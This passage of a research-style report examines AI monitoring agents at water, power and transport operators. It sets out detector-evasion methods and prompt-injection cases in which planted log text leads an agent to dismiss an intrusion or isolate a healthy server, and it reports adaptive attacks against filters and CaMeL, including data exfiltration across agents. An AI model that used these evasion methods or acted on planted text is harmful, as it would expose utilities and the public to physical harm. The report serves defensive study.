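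*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) scores individual processes and actions instead of whole graphs, a change that Goyal and colleagues had suggested. Mimicry modestly reduced its accuracy but did not hide the malicious behaviour. However, this test added only 1,000 to 5,000 edges, far fewer than the original attacks needed.

These results show that the 2023 attack no longer works everywhere, but they don't show that the detectors resist mimicry in general. An intruder who knew how *ProvAgent* works would make the hijacked browser load web pages instead of imitating a backup. The shared test data are another problem. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) audited recordings from the same US exercise and found that most give limited evidence for comparing learned detectors. A model can learn to rely on quirks in how the logs were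 collected that would not exist on another network.

### Sensor readings

An intruder who reaches the OT network and tampers with the pumps also changes the flow, pressure and tank level. One type of detector, an autoencoder, learns to reproduce normal sets of readings from the relationships between them. It reproduces abnormal sets badly, so its error serves as the alarm score:

error = (1/*n*) × the sum over all *n* sensors of (reading − reproduced reading)²

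*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies an intruder who can change some of the readings on their way from the PLCs to the control room. It uses data from a simulated water network with 43 variables and from a physical testbed in Singapore with 82 sensors.

They compared three ways to hide an attack. The intruder can replay readings recorded on a normal day. An intruder who knows the detector's internals and threshold can adjust the worst-fitting readings one at a time until the error falls below the threshold. An intruder who knows only the general type of detector can record normal traffic, train another autoencoder on it, and use that autoencoder to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones. The table gives the detection rate, which is the share of moments under attack that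 the detector flagged.

| Readings the intruder can change | Method | Simulated network | Testbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| All | Replay | 0% | 7% |
| All | Knows the detector | 14% | 7% |
| All | Trained on recorded traffic | 14% | 31% |
| Those from one PLC | Replay | 36% | 64% |
| Those from one PLC | Knows the detector | 34% | 12% |
| Those from one PLC | Trained on recorded traffic | 34% | 36% |
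| Those from one PLC, with no view of the others | Trained on recorded traffic | 39% | 45% |

Replay is simple and very effective for an intruder who controls every variable. With partial control, it can make the attack easier to detect, because a tank level replayed from yesterday may not match today's pump flow. In one series of tests on the simulated network, the detector flagged more of the attack when the intruder replayed fewer than 40 of the 43 variables than when the intruder concealed nothing.

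The third method needs little preparation. On the testbed, an intruder who could change every reading cut the detection rate to 24% using 16 hours of recorded normal readings. The researchers also ran five attacks on the live testbed, altering the readings within milliseconds, and the detector missed all five.

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) attacked detectors of malicious traffic on industrial networks, and their paper, *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, suggests that some intruders can evade detection without changing any readings. Such detectors usually count and average messages over fixed time windows. Suppose an attack sends 60 messages in one ten-second window, and a detector treats more than 50 as abnormal. If the attacker delays the last 15 slightly, so that they fall in the next window, the detector counts 45 and then 15, both below its limit. The detectors in the paper used trained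 models instead of a single limit, but they too depended on which window a message fell into.

The attacker controls only the timing of its own messages and never tests them against the detector. This method made attacks that sent enough messages harder to detect, but barely changed detection of the others. An attack that could query the detector repeatedly succeeded more often, but on a live network those queries could expose the attacker.

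### What physical laws and independent sensors can expose

The water in the utility's tank has to come from somewhere. If *A* is the tank's floor area and *h* the water level, then:

*A* × (change in *h* per hour) = inflow − outflow

Suppose the tank's cross-sectional area *A* is 100 square metres and the town uses 40 cubic metres of water an hour. An intruder stops the pumps, so the level falls by 40 centimetres an hour, and freezes the level reading to hide this. The flow meters still show nothing entering and 40 cubic metres an hour leaving, which contradicts a steady level, so the intruder has to fake the inflow too. The pumps then appear to deliver water without using electricity, and a pressure gauge at the foot of the tank still shows the level falling, so the intruder has to fake the power and pressure readings as well.

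The contradiction remains if even one of these readings reaches the monitor by a route the intruder doesn't control. A gauge that reports through separate equipment would help, as would an employee who reads the level at the tank. A second level sensor wired to the same PLC would not help, because whoever controls the PLC can alter both readings. Cryptographic authentication of sensor signals can also stop an intruder from altering them in transit, though it somewhat hinders normal operations. It would not protect readings from an intruder who has broken into the machine that runs the detector.

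An intruder can gradually shift a learned record of normal behaviour, but not the balance equation. The monitor still has to allow for meter error, though. If the meters' combined error can reach 2 cubic metres an hour, the monitor has to tolerate a mismatch of that size, and an intruder could lower the tank's level by 2 centimetres an hour while the reported level stays constant. After a day the level would be 48 centimetres lower than reported. A check on daily totals could catch this if the meters' errors are random, because random errors largely cancel out while the mismatch caused by the intruder accumulates.

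Physical checks also work only where there are sensors. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit of SWaT, a water treatment testbed, in which checks based on relationships extracted from past readings flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 physical attacks. The others affected stages without meters or stayed within normal variation.

An intruder who controls all the relevant signals can make false readings consistent with physical laws. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulates an attacker who sits between the controller and a process that adds fluoride to water. The attacker learns a model of the process, secretly changes the level the process maintains, and sends the controller the readings it expects. CUSUM, a detector that adds up small deviations from a prediction until they pass a limit, was sensitive to its settings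 and weak against gradual attacks. PASAD, which looks for changes in the pattern of a signal, was more reliable. The simulation used a simplified model of a single process, so a plant with more interlocking measurements should be harder to attack undetected.

### Making detectors harder to evade

Adversarial training teaches a detector with disguised attacks. Developers choose the model's parameters to minimise its error on the worst disguise they allow:

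minimise over the parameters: the sum over training examples *x* of the largest error for any change in Δ(*x*)

The set Δ(*x*) contains the permitted changes, such as adding harmless code. In the password-stealer example, this training would push the weight of *c* towards zero, so padding would stop working. The training does not cover changes outside the set, so the attacker would look for one of those next.

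Adversarial training also requires examples of attacks. Erba and colleagues argue that it does not apply to their type of detector, because the detector learns only from normal readings and operators cannot safely stage attacks on their own plant. Sang and colleagues raise a similar objection for process records, where malicious examples are scarce.

A simulator or testbed can supply some of the missing attacks. Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, used software to generate more than 600 attacks on a simulated chemical plant and a robotic arm, and repeatedly retrained a detector on the ones it misjudged. The retrained detector identified 89 of 103 test attacks on the plant and 38 of 44 on the arm. The software generated attacks to cause a dangerous state or stop the machine, not to hide the evidence from the finished detector, so the results support retraining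 against new kinds of sabotage more than against concealment.

An ensemble combines several detectors, as Cylance's product did, so that a disguise made for one may fail against another. Goyal and colleagues tested this with three of their detectors. The disguise for ProvDetector did not fool the other two, and the disguise for those two did not fool ProvDetector. Applying both disguises evaded all three detectors when the ProvDetector disguise came first, but when it came last, the other two detected the attack. The ensemble made the attacker do more work but did not prevent the attack.

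If an ensemble raises an alert whenever any one of its detectors does, false alerts add up, as they do when an operator combines several agents that way. Voting reduces false alerts, but it also means an attacker has to defeat fewer detectors. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* requires four votes out of seven, so an attack that receives only three raises no alert.

Ensembles probably help most when the attacker cannot test attacks against them. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls one machine on the network and never sees the detectors' predictions, but an attacker who buys the same product can see its predictions.

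A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no change of a specified kind will get an attack past the detector. In the password-stealer example, the developer can obtain one by limiting the total reduction from harmless features to 1. The score then can't fall below 2.5, and the alert fires however much padding the attacker adds. But a legitimate administration tool with *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, which used to score 1.5, now scores 2.5 and causes a false alarm. The guarantee also covers only additions. If the attacker sends the passwords out by a route that the detector doesn't measure, *b* falls to 0 and the score to 2, which raises no alert even without padding.

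*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) criticises earlier guarantees for covering only small changes, which is unrealistic for malware. According to *SoK*, a guarantee about process records also requires the records to match what happened on the machine. Mimicry leaves the records accurate, but an intruder who deletes or backdates entries can invalidate the conclusions of even a sound method. Before relying on such a guarantee, the water utility would have to copy its logs promptly to a machine that an intruder on the history server cannot change.

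## What a misled agent can do to a power, water or transport system

A monitoring agent that misreads a log at a water utility can cause physical harm by letting an intruder reach the pumps or by disconnecting a machine that operators need to run them. The amount of harm depends largely on equipment the agent doesn't control, such as a float switch in the tank or a hand-operated valve.

### Why isolating a machine costs more in OT

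When an office computer looks infected, the security team can disconnect it, wipe it and restart it, and one employee loses an afternoon. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, explains that this routine suits OT badly because many industrial processes run continuously. Operators have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, and even a restart may be unacceptable. Some controllers must also respond within a fixed time, and a delay too short for an office worker to notice can disrupt the process. The guide puts human safety first and protection of the process second, and it rejects any security measure that impairs safety.

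The equipment is also old. NIST puts the usual lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five in IT. Some OT components have too little memory for security software or lack basic features such as password protection. A single vendor often supports them and may withdraw support if the operator installs other companies' software without approval. If the agent disconnects such a machine, the operator may need the vendor to restore it safely.

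Barnes's containment tests, which simulated office systems, give no indication of how a model would weigh a stopped pump against a possible intruder.

### When the agent dismisses a real intrusion

If the outsider's false note about a scheduled test leads the agent to close the alert on the 01:12 exploit, nobody wakes the on-call engineer. The intruder then steals a password, logs in to the history server at 01:48 and continues towards the control room. Several barriers that don't depend on the agent's verdict could still stop the intruder.

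| The intruder controls | What could still stop the intruder | What would defeat that barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | A firewall between the office and OT networks, or a link that only sends data out of OT | The forgotten rule that lets the web server through |
| History server | Separate passwords for the control room, and an engineering workstation that staff switch off between uses | A contractor's account that works on every machine |
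| Engineering workstation | A key switch on the PLC that blocks new programs | A key left in the programming position, or commands sent through the operators' screens, which the switch may not block |
| PLC | A float switch or relief valve that works without the PLC | A safety device that relies on the same PLC |
| Pumps and displayed readings | Staff who read gauges on site and run the pumps by hand | Staff who trust the screens, or who have never run the pumps by hand |

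A correct verdict at 01:12 would have given the utility up to 36 minutes to disconnect the web server before the intruder reached the history server. A faster intruder would leave less time. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a test in which the consultancy Booz Allen let unnamed AI models attack a replica of a factory network. Firewalls and network separation slowed the models or exposed them, but the models often found another route. In one run, a model got from the outer boundary to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells security services and the network was only a replica, but the result suggests that an engineer who has to wake up and log in could be too late even after a correct verdict.

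Suppose the intruder reaches the PLCs, keeps the well pumps running and freezes the displayed tank level. The pumps deliver 100 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 40, so the level in a tank of 100 square metres rises by 60 centimetres an hour. With 1.2 metres to spare, the tank overflows after two hours. A float switch wired directly to the pumps' power supply would stop the pumps before then, regardless of the PLC's commands. Hammer describes a similar incident in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*. In Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, attackers guessed the password to a control screen run by a vendor, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. The account mentions no monitoring agent.

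The dosing pump limits how far an intruder can raise the chlorine dose. If the normal dose is 1 milligram per litre and the pump can deliver at most three times that, the water cannot exceed 3 milligrams per litre, which is below the US limit of 4. The tank also slows the change. If it holds 400 cubic metres of well-mixed water and 40 flow through each hour, the concentration would reach about 1.8 milligrams per litre after five hours, and a hand test in that time would reveal the rise. The pump's size gives no protection against an intruder who turns the dose off. To catch that, the utility needs a chlorine sensor that reports by a separate route, or regular tests by staff.

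At the regional electricity company, protective relays serve a similar purpose to the float switch. They can detect a fault and open a circuit breaker without the control room. But intruders can also reach safety equipment. In 2017, attackers broke into the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

### When the agent isolates a healthy server

Suppose that at 17:40 on a hot day the agent isolates the server that supplies the operators' screens. The server is healthy, but planted text or suspicious activity nearby has misled the agent. The screens stop updating. Some display software marks old readings as stale, but other software leaves the last values in place, so the operators may not notice at once. The PLCs keep running their programs.

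Whether the town keeps its water supply depends on how the tank level reaches the controllers at the wells. If the level sensor sends its readings directly to them, the pumps start and stop as usual, and the operators lose only their view of the system. If the readings pass through the isolated server, the controllers stop receiving them. Controllers programmed to stop the pumps in that case would leave the town with only the water in the tank, and 400 cubic metres would last ten hours. Controllers programmed to keep the pumps in their last state could overflow the tank in two hours, unless the float switch stops the pumps.

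Someone can drive to the tank, read the gauge and start the pumps by hand. With the pumps off, the level falls by 1.2 metres in three hours, so a visit every few hours would be enough. The utility could cope like this for some time, provided someone notices the problem and knows how to run the pumps.

Reconnecting the server may take longer than disconnecting it, because the agent has reported that the machine is compromised and the engineer has to check this report before letting the machine back on the network. CISA lists longer recovery among the effects of AI decisions that people cannot explain.

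The attacks on US water systems in July 2026 had similar effects from a different cause. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* reports that attackers locked operators out of internet-connected PLCs by changing passwords, and cut the controllers off by changing their network addresses. Some utilities had to operate manually for a sustained period, and the attacks led to boil-water notices. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) adds that federal agencies reported flooding and losses of pressure. When pressure drops, contaminated groundwater can seep into leaky pipes. More than 30 systems in Minnesota came under attack, and state officials said the attacks disrupted operations at some of them but drinking water remained safe. Manual operation therefore appears to have prevented much of the possible harm,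 although the accounts do not report how close any utility came to running dry.

Operators who can no longer see a process may also shut it down, even if it is still under control. In 2020, ransomware spread from a US gas operator's office network to its control network and encrypted the screens. According to Hammer, the attack never affected the controllers, and the operator never lost control but still shut down operations.

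Operators have less time to react to a problem on a power grid than with a water tank, because the grid stores little energy. The US-Canadian task force on the blackout of August 2003 found that alarm software at an Ohio utility had failed without the operators' knowledge. Lines then failed one after another while the operators believed the system was sound, and the blackout affected about 50 million people. The causes included software faults and overgrown trees, but no attack. If a misled agent isolated the electricity company's alarm server during a heatwave, the relays would still protect individual lines, but the operators might not know that they had to reduce the load on the rest.

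In air transport, operators can stop new departures but not flights already in the air. On 13 November 2026, a network failure disrupted 17 of the 22 US centres that control traffic between airports, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for nearly five hours. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that about 3,500 aircraft were airborne and that controllers used the remaining radio and radar feeds to land them safely. The FAA found no evidence of a cyberattack, and officials blamed ageing equipment rather than the agency's new AI system, according to *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026).

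The contractor helped contain that failure by blocking traffic from two sites that seemed to be flooding the network. An agent with the authority to do the same could have shortened the outage. But if an attacker had planted records that led the agent to block two healthy sites instead, controllers would have lost some of the radio and radar they were relying on.

### Alarms, lost skills and dependence

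An agent can also make an operator less effective gradually, through repeated false alarms. The risk table in CISA's December 2025 guidance warns that false alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns, distract operators and lead them into further mistakes. Even a few a day could have this effect at the water utility. If the agent passed on 1.2% of 1,000 false alerts a day, the rate AIDA achieved in its test, the on-call engineer would receive about 12 false calls a day, or four in an eight-hour night, and might well silence the phone after a week.

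According to the same table, people who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skills to run equipment manually. An operator who doubts the screens is the last barrier against an intruder who falsifies them, and someone must be able to start a pump by hand when a server is isolated. Staff have less reason to practise either skill after an agent has worked well for two years.

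CISA advises operators to train staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, voltage and their own senses. It also says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The table is useful as a list of risks to check for, but it doesn't estimate how likely each one is or how quickly skills fade.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, and millions of Windows computers crashed. This is the best-documented example of privileged monitoring software disabling the machines it protects. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update contained detection patterns written by the company's engineers, separate from the AI models in the same product. Neither an attack nor an AI agent's decision caused the crashes.

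Falcon compares activity on a computer with such patterns. One type of pattern had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no damage for months because every earlier pattern accepted anything in the 21st field. One of the new patterns required a particular value there, so the software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list in memory, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the pattern because it was written to expect 21 values.

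In an ordinary program, such an error would usually crash only that program. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch every process and block malicious ones. An error there crashes the whole machine. That part also loads early in startup to catch malware that starts before other software, which helps explain why the affected computers crashed again each time they restarted.

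Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike's update was live for only 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Even so, it took television stations off the air, disrupted air travel and led to cancelled hospital appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*.

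Withdrawing the update did not fix computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them one at a time. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online again by the evening of 24 July, nearly six days after the update, and about 99% by 29 July. Because these percentages include sensors on computers that never crashed, the share of crashed computers still down on those dates must have been higher than these figures suggest.

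A similar fault at the water utility could disable the operators' screens, the history server and the engineering workstation at once. The PLCs don't run Windows, so they would keep working, but the utility would lose its view of the pumps and its tool for reprogramming the PLCs. A misled agent would normally do less damage, since it acts on the machines named in its evidence. But if it had permission to isolate any machine, it could affect just as many.

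### How one failure spreads to many operators

CrowdStrike's customers had their systems fail at the same time because they ran the same software. Operators of monitoring agents may also share a model, a threat feed, a cloud service and a contractor. Their agents could then miss the same exploits. One false entry in a shared threat feed could also cause the agents at 20 utilities to each isolate a healthy server on the same evening.

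Simultaneous failures are harder to repair than the same number spread over a year. Suppose one contractor serves all 20 utilities with four technicians, each working alone and needing three hours per site. The contractor could get a single utility running normally again in three hours, but would need 15 hours if all 20 failed together. After ten hours, when a tank like the water utility's would be empty, the technicians would have finished at 12 utilities, and the other eight would depend on their own staff to run the pumps.

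The attacks of July 2026 exploited a similar concentration, although the defenders were not using AI. Hackers targeted internet-connected PLCs at more than 100 US water systems that month, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*, and the federal warning named a single maker's controllers.

A cloud failure can disable both the agent and its means of raising an alarm. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that a Microsoft 365 outage began on 12 November 2026 and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Most users could not open their mailboxes, and many messages arrived late. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* says that many customers also lost access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and Defender, its security product. Ticong (2026) warns in *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* that critical security alerts might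 not arrive during such an outage. If the water utility's agent ran on that service and sent its warnings by e-mail, an intruder could have gone unreported for almost a day.

Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI caused the outage. A fix from July 2026 contained a hidden defect, which surfaced when traffic rose while some servers were out of service. According to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage*, software automatically redirected requests from failed servers to healthy ones. This usually keeps a service running, but here it overloaded the remaining servers, and at the worst point more than 80% of them stopped responding. Automatic isolation could go wrong in the same way. Cutting off a suspect server is sensible if a backup can take over its work, but it does harm if the agent then treats the sudden activity on the backup as another sign of an attack. In its table, CISA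 attributes this kind of cascading failure to tighter coupling between actions.

CrowdStrike sent out its faulty patterns without a staged rollout, in which a company tries an update on a few machines before sending it to the rest. It adopted staged rollouts afterwards. Microsoft released its July fix in stages over several weeks, but the defect caused no visible trouble for more than three months. A model with a planted backdoor could pass a staged rollout in the same way if its trigger did not appear during the rollout.

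Shared contractors are another route. The FAA's failure began at one remote site in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was installing a router. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* reports that the disruption contributed to more than 18,000 cancelled flights in three days. The FAA's administrator blamed a bad installation, while L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

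### No public case, and what might stay hidden

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone manipulating a monitoring agent inside a power, water or transport operator. Malware written to mislead AI systems that read it has no identified infrastructure victim, and the successful attacks on agents were tests. In an intrusion at several Mexican government organisations, the attacker used AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, and singled out a water-sector management interface as a route towards OT. Help Net Security reports no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems, and the AI was working for the attacker rather than monitoring the network for the operator.

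Few operators have such agents in production, so there may have been little to attack. But a case could also occur without becoming public. Reporting rules generally depend on an incident's effects, such as a long interruption of service, and the reports often go to an authority that keeps them confidential. CISA describes the sharing of information about AI incidents as voluntary. Several kinds of manipulation could therefore remain out of sight:

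- An agent dismisses an intrusion, and nobody ever discovers the intruder.
- Planted text changes a verdict, but a firewall stops the attack and the service continues.
- The operator reports a stolen password as the cause and leaves out the alert that the agent closed.
- The agent isolates a healthy server, and staff record it as a software fault.

The last two can happen in good faith if the operator has not kept records of what the agent read and did. Those records may belong to a vendor. After the FAA's outage, which affected more than 1.5 million passengers, the transportation secretary said L3Harris had failed to hand over network logs he had requested. The company replied that FAA officials had been able to see the logs at its headquarters since the day after the outage. A small utility that suspected its agent of closing the wrong alert would have far less power than the FAA to obtain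 its vendor's logs.

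## Which defences work, and what they cost

The best-tested defence against false explanations in logs removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. This suits an agent that repairs faults, but a monitoring agent often needs the text as evidence. Other defences screen the text, separate the model that reads it from the one that plans, or limit what a misled agent can do.

### Replacing outsiders' text

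Pasquini and colleagues developed a defence called AIOpsShield against their own attack on operations agents. The operator sets it up before putting the agent into service:

1. Software explores the application and lists the places where an outsider can enter data, such as forms, web addresses and browser fields. Staff add any that it missed.
2. The software sends requests with a unique marker in each of those places.
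3. It searches the resulting logs, measurements and traces for the marker, including copies with different capitalisation or in a common encoding.
4. For each kind of record that contains the marker, it builds a template that separates the fixed parts from the variable ones. It labels the variable parts and flags those that contained the marker as untrusted.

If records follow a strict format, the software derives the template directly. For looser text, a language model writes a search pattern. A real attacker may use characters that the marker lacks, so the software tests the pattern on five copies of the record with random characters in place of the marker. If the pattern fails, the model tries again. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that a person also check the templates.

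Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates and replaces the untrusted values with neutral labels. In one example, a failed login has a false diagnosis in the username field, which AIOpsShield replaces with "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one username appears in 50 errors. Staff can still read the original records. At the water utility, AIOpsShield would replace the note in the 01:12 request, which claimed that the upload was a test, with a label for a browser, so the agent would not see the claim.

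The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the online shop and 12 for the hotel system. None of the original attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them. They did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and searched for an entry point without a template. They argue that the operator is better placed to find such gaps because it can inspect the application's code and logs, while an outsider usually sees only the public side. But the operator would have to repeat the setup whenever an update added a form or changed a log format.

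Removing text could also make the agent worse at its job. To check, the researchers gave a GPT-4.1-based agent 12 tasks that involved finding, explaining or fixing faults, with three attempts at each and no attack. It succeeded in 18 of 36 attempts without AIOpsShield and 17 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the agent failed five tasks on every attempt in both conditions, so only the other seven could show a loss. The faults were wrong network ports and a missing database account, which text from outsiders would not help diagnose.

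The 2026 review *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* repeats the conclusion that the defence does not harm normal performance. That conclusion comes from tests of operations agents and may not hold for an agent that looks for attacks.

### When the attacker's text is the evidence

Some exploits consist of text that an outsider types, such as a database command entered in a login form to make the website reveal customer records. If AIOpsShield replaces the contents of that field with "User#12", it hides both the exploit and any excuse next to it. The agent could still detect the 01:12 exploit at the water utility, because the operating system records that the web server started a shell. The agent would be more likely to miss an attack whose only trace was the content of a request.

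*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) assumes that attackers can write text that appears word for word in telemetry, and argues that this assumption should become standard for such systems. Decoys, fake resources that defenders create to attract intruders, increase the exposure because an intruder can write anything in a decoy that accepts files and expect a defender to read it. Removing everything an intruder writes would defeat much of the purpose of decoys, which is to learn what intruders do.

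AIOpsShield's setup tests only the application's public entry points, so it would not cover text that an intruder writes in command lines or scripts. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that AIOpsShield cannot stop an attacker who corrupts the agent's other inputs. If the operator extended the method to every command line, the agent would lose some of its best evidence of malicious code.

As a compromise, a conventional rule could scan the original field and pass the agent only a description of what it matched, such as "contains a database command". The agent would then be alerted to the exploit without processing the attacker's text. But it would receive alerts only for patterns that someone had written a rule for, and detecting other patterns is part of the reason for using a language model.

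### Why filters miss false diagnoses

Operators can also leave the text in place and screen it with an injection filter, usually a separate model that blocks text resembling an attempt to manipulate the agent. Pasquini and colleagues tested three filters on the false diagnoses from their main experiment. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of the diagnoses. DataSentinel, which its developers trained against a simulated adaptive attacker, flagged 15%. None of the filters blocked any harmless text.

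A false diagnosis contains no obvious instruction for a filter to detect. The filter could recognise it as an attack only by working out whether the diagnosis was true, which is the agent's job.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result from a newer test that used a different kind of text. Adding a set of standard checks around Phi-4, a small open-weight model, raised the share of 200 malicious entries that the system caught from 25.0% to 94.5%, and the system blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log lines. To make the malicious entries, the researchers took prompts designed to get harmful content out of chatbots from public collections and inserted them into log formats. Such requests stand out in a server log, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the checks prevent false diagnoses.

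The checks were slow because each accepted message needed three model calls: one to check the input, one to do the work and one to check the output. They raised the median time per message from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on the test machine. If the regional electricity company sent one message for each of its 10,000 daily alerts, that machine would need about 39 hours to process them. When a smaller model screened messages first, the median fell to 0.18 seconds, but the system caught only 58.0% of the malicious entries.

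A simple program that undoes common disguises, such as look-alike letters and encoded text, caught all 50 disguised entries in the test without calling a model.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can keep rewriting a text until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted. In most of the automated attacks, software proposed a text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write the next version. More than 500 people also joined a contest to break defences by hand.

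The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The table gives the results for several defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
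| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected orders | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

Spotlighting and sandwiching had kept the success rate of a fixed list of attacks as low as 1%. The adaptive attackers also bypassed DataSentinel, the best of the three filters against false diagnoses, in every case. The automated search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios that both it and people attempted, while the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

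These rates apply to an attacker with ample computing power and useful feedback, such as a filter's confidence score. An outsider who sends requests to the water utility can't see the score or the agent's verdict, but an attacker who buys the same product can get that feedback in private. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The results also cast doubt on simpler defences for logs. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, tagging fields as untrusted reduced the average success rate of planted text from 26.6% to 17.3%, but the attacks were not adapted to the tagging. Tagging resembles spotlighting, so it would probably protect less against an attacker who could test attacks against it beforehand.

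More recent models resist many attacks without an added defence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results date from March 2026 and do not cover later models. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who made 139 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success, and a public website can receive that many requests in minutes.

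### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL, a defence that Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not depend on the model recognising an attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it splits the work between two language models and conventional software. The planner model receives the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a plan. The reader model processes untrusted data but cannot use tools. The software carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks security rules before every tool call.

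For the 01:12 alert at the water utility, the planner might write this plan:

1. Fetch the web server's records for the hour around the alert.
2. Ask the reader whether they show scheduled work.
3. If they do, close the alert. Otherwise, wake the on-call engineer.

The outsider's note cannot make the agent install software, because the plan has no such step. It can still cause the reader to misclassify the upload as a scheduled test, and the software will then close the alert, as the plan specifies for scheduled tests. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data cannot add steps to the plan, but the data can still influence which planned steps the software takes.

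This gap matters more for a monitoring agent than for most other agents, because a wrong verdict can leave an intruder on the network even if the agent issues no command. The utility could forbid the agent to close an alert on the basis of text written by outsiders. But the evidence often contains such text, so the rule could also send the engineer many harmless alerts.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness by giving five models 112 tasks about industrial equipment, such as identifying the sensors relevant to an overheating compressor. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes performance on a different set of tasks as comparable with and without CaMeL, so the loss of usefulness depends on the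 task.

Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. If a result shows that another step is necessary, an ordinary agent can add it, but CaMeL can follow only the paths in its plan. In other failures, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the plan continued with the wrong data. In a security investigation, that could mean clearing a server of suspicion based on logs from the wrong hour.

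An investigation often depends on steps that nobody could plan in detail. At the water utility, the agent traced the intruder to the history server by using each result to choose its next search. A planner could cover part of this by planning to search for every exposed account on every machine, but it could not design a new search around an unexpected finding. If it read each result before choosing the next step, it would gain that flexibility but lose the guarantee. Pasquini and colleagues likewise argue that defences based on policies or expected behaviour do not generalise easily to incident response. CaMeL is better suited to routine alerts with a fixed procedure, such as repeated failed logins.

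The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents based on GPT-5.2, each with its own CaMeL protection. One read a database, a coordinator summarised the result, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The coordinator included the summary in its instructions to the third agent, so the third agent's planner treated an order hidden in the database as trusted, and the agent e-mailed the data to the attacker. Designs such as Tsegai and colleagues' AIDA, which passes evidence between roles, could have the same problem under CaMeL.

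The researchers solve this by sending untrusted data through a separate channel that the receiving planner cannot read. In a larger test, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and in none with the separate channel. On the industrial tasks, the channel reduced the task success rate by a further 3.2 percentage points. The attacks came from a fixed set, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL. The researchers caution that this resistance is not evidence of general immunity.

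### Checking the whole plan

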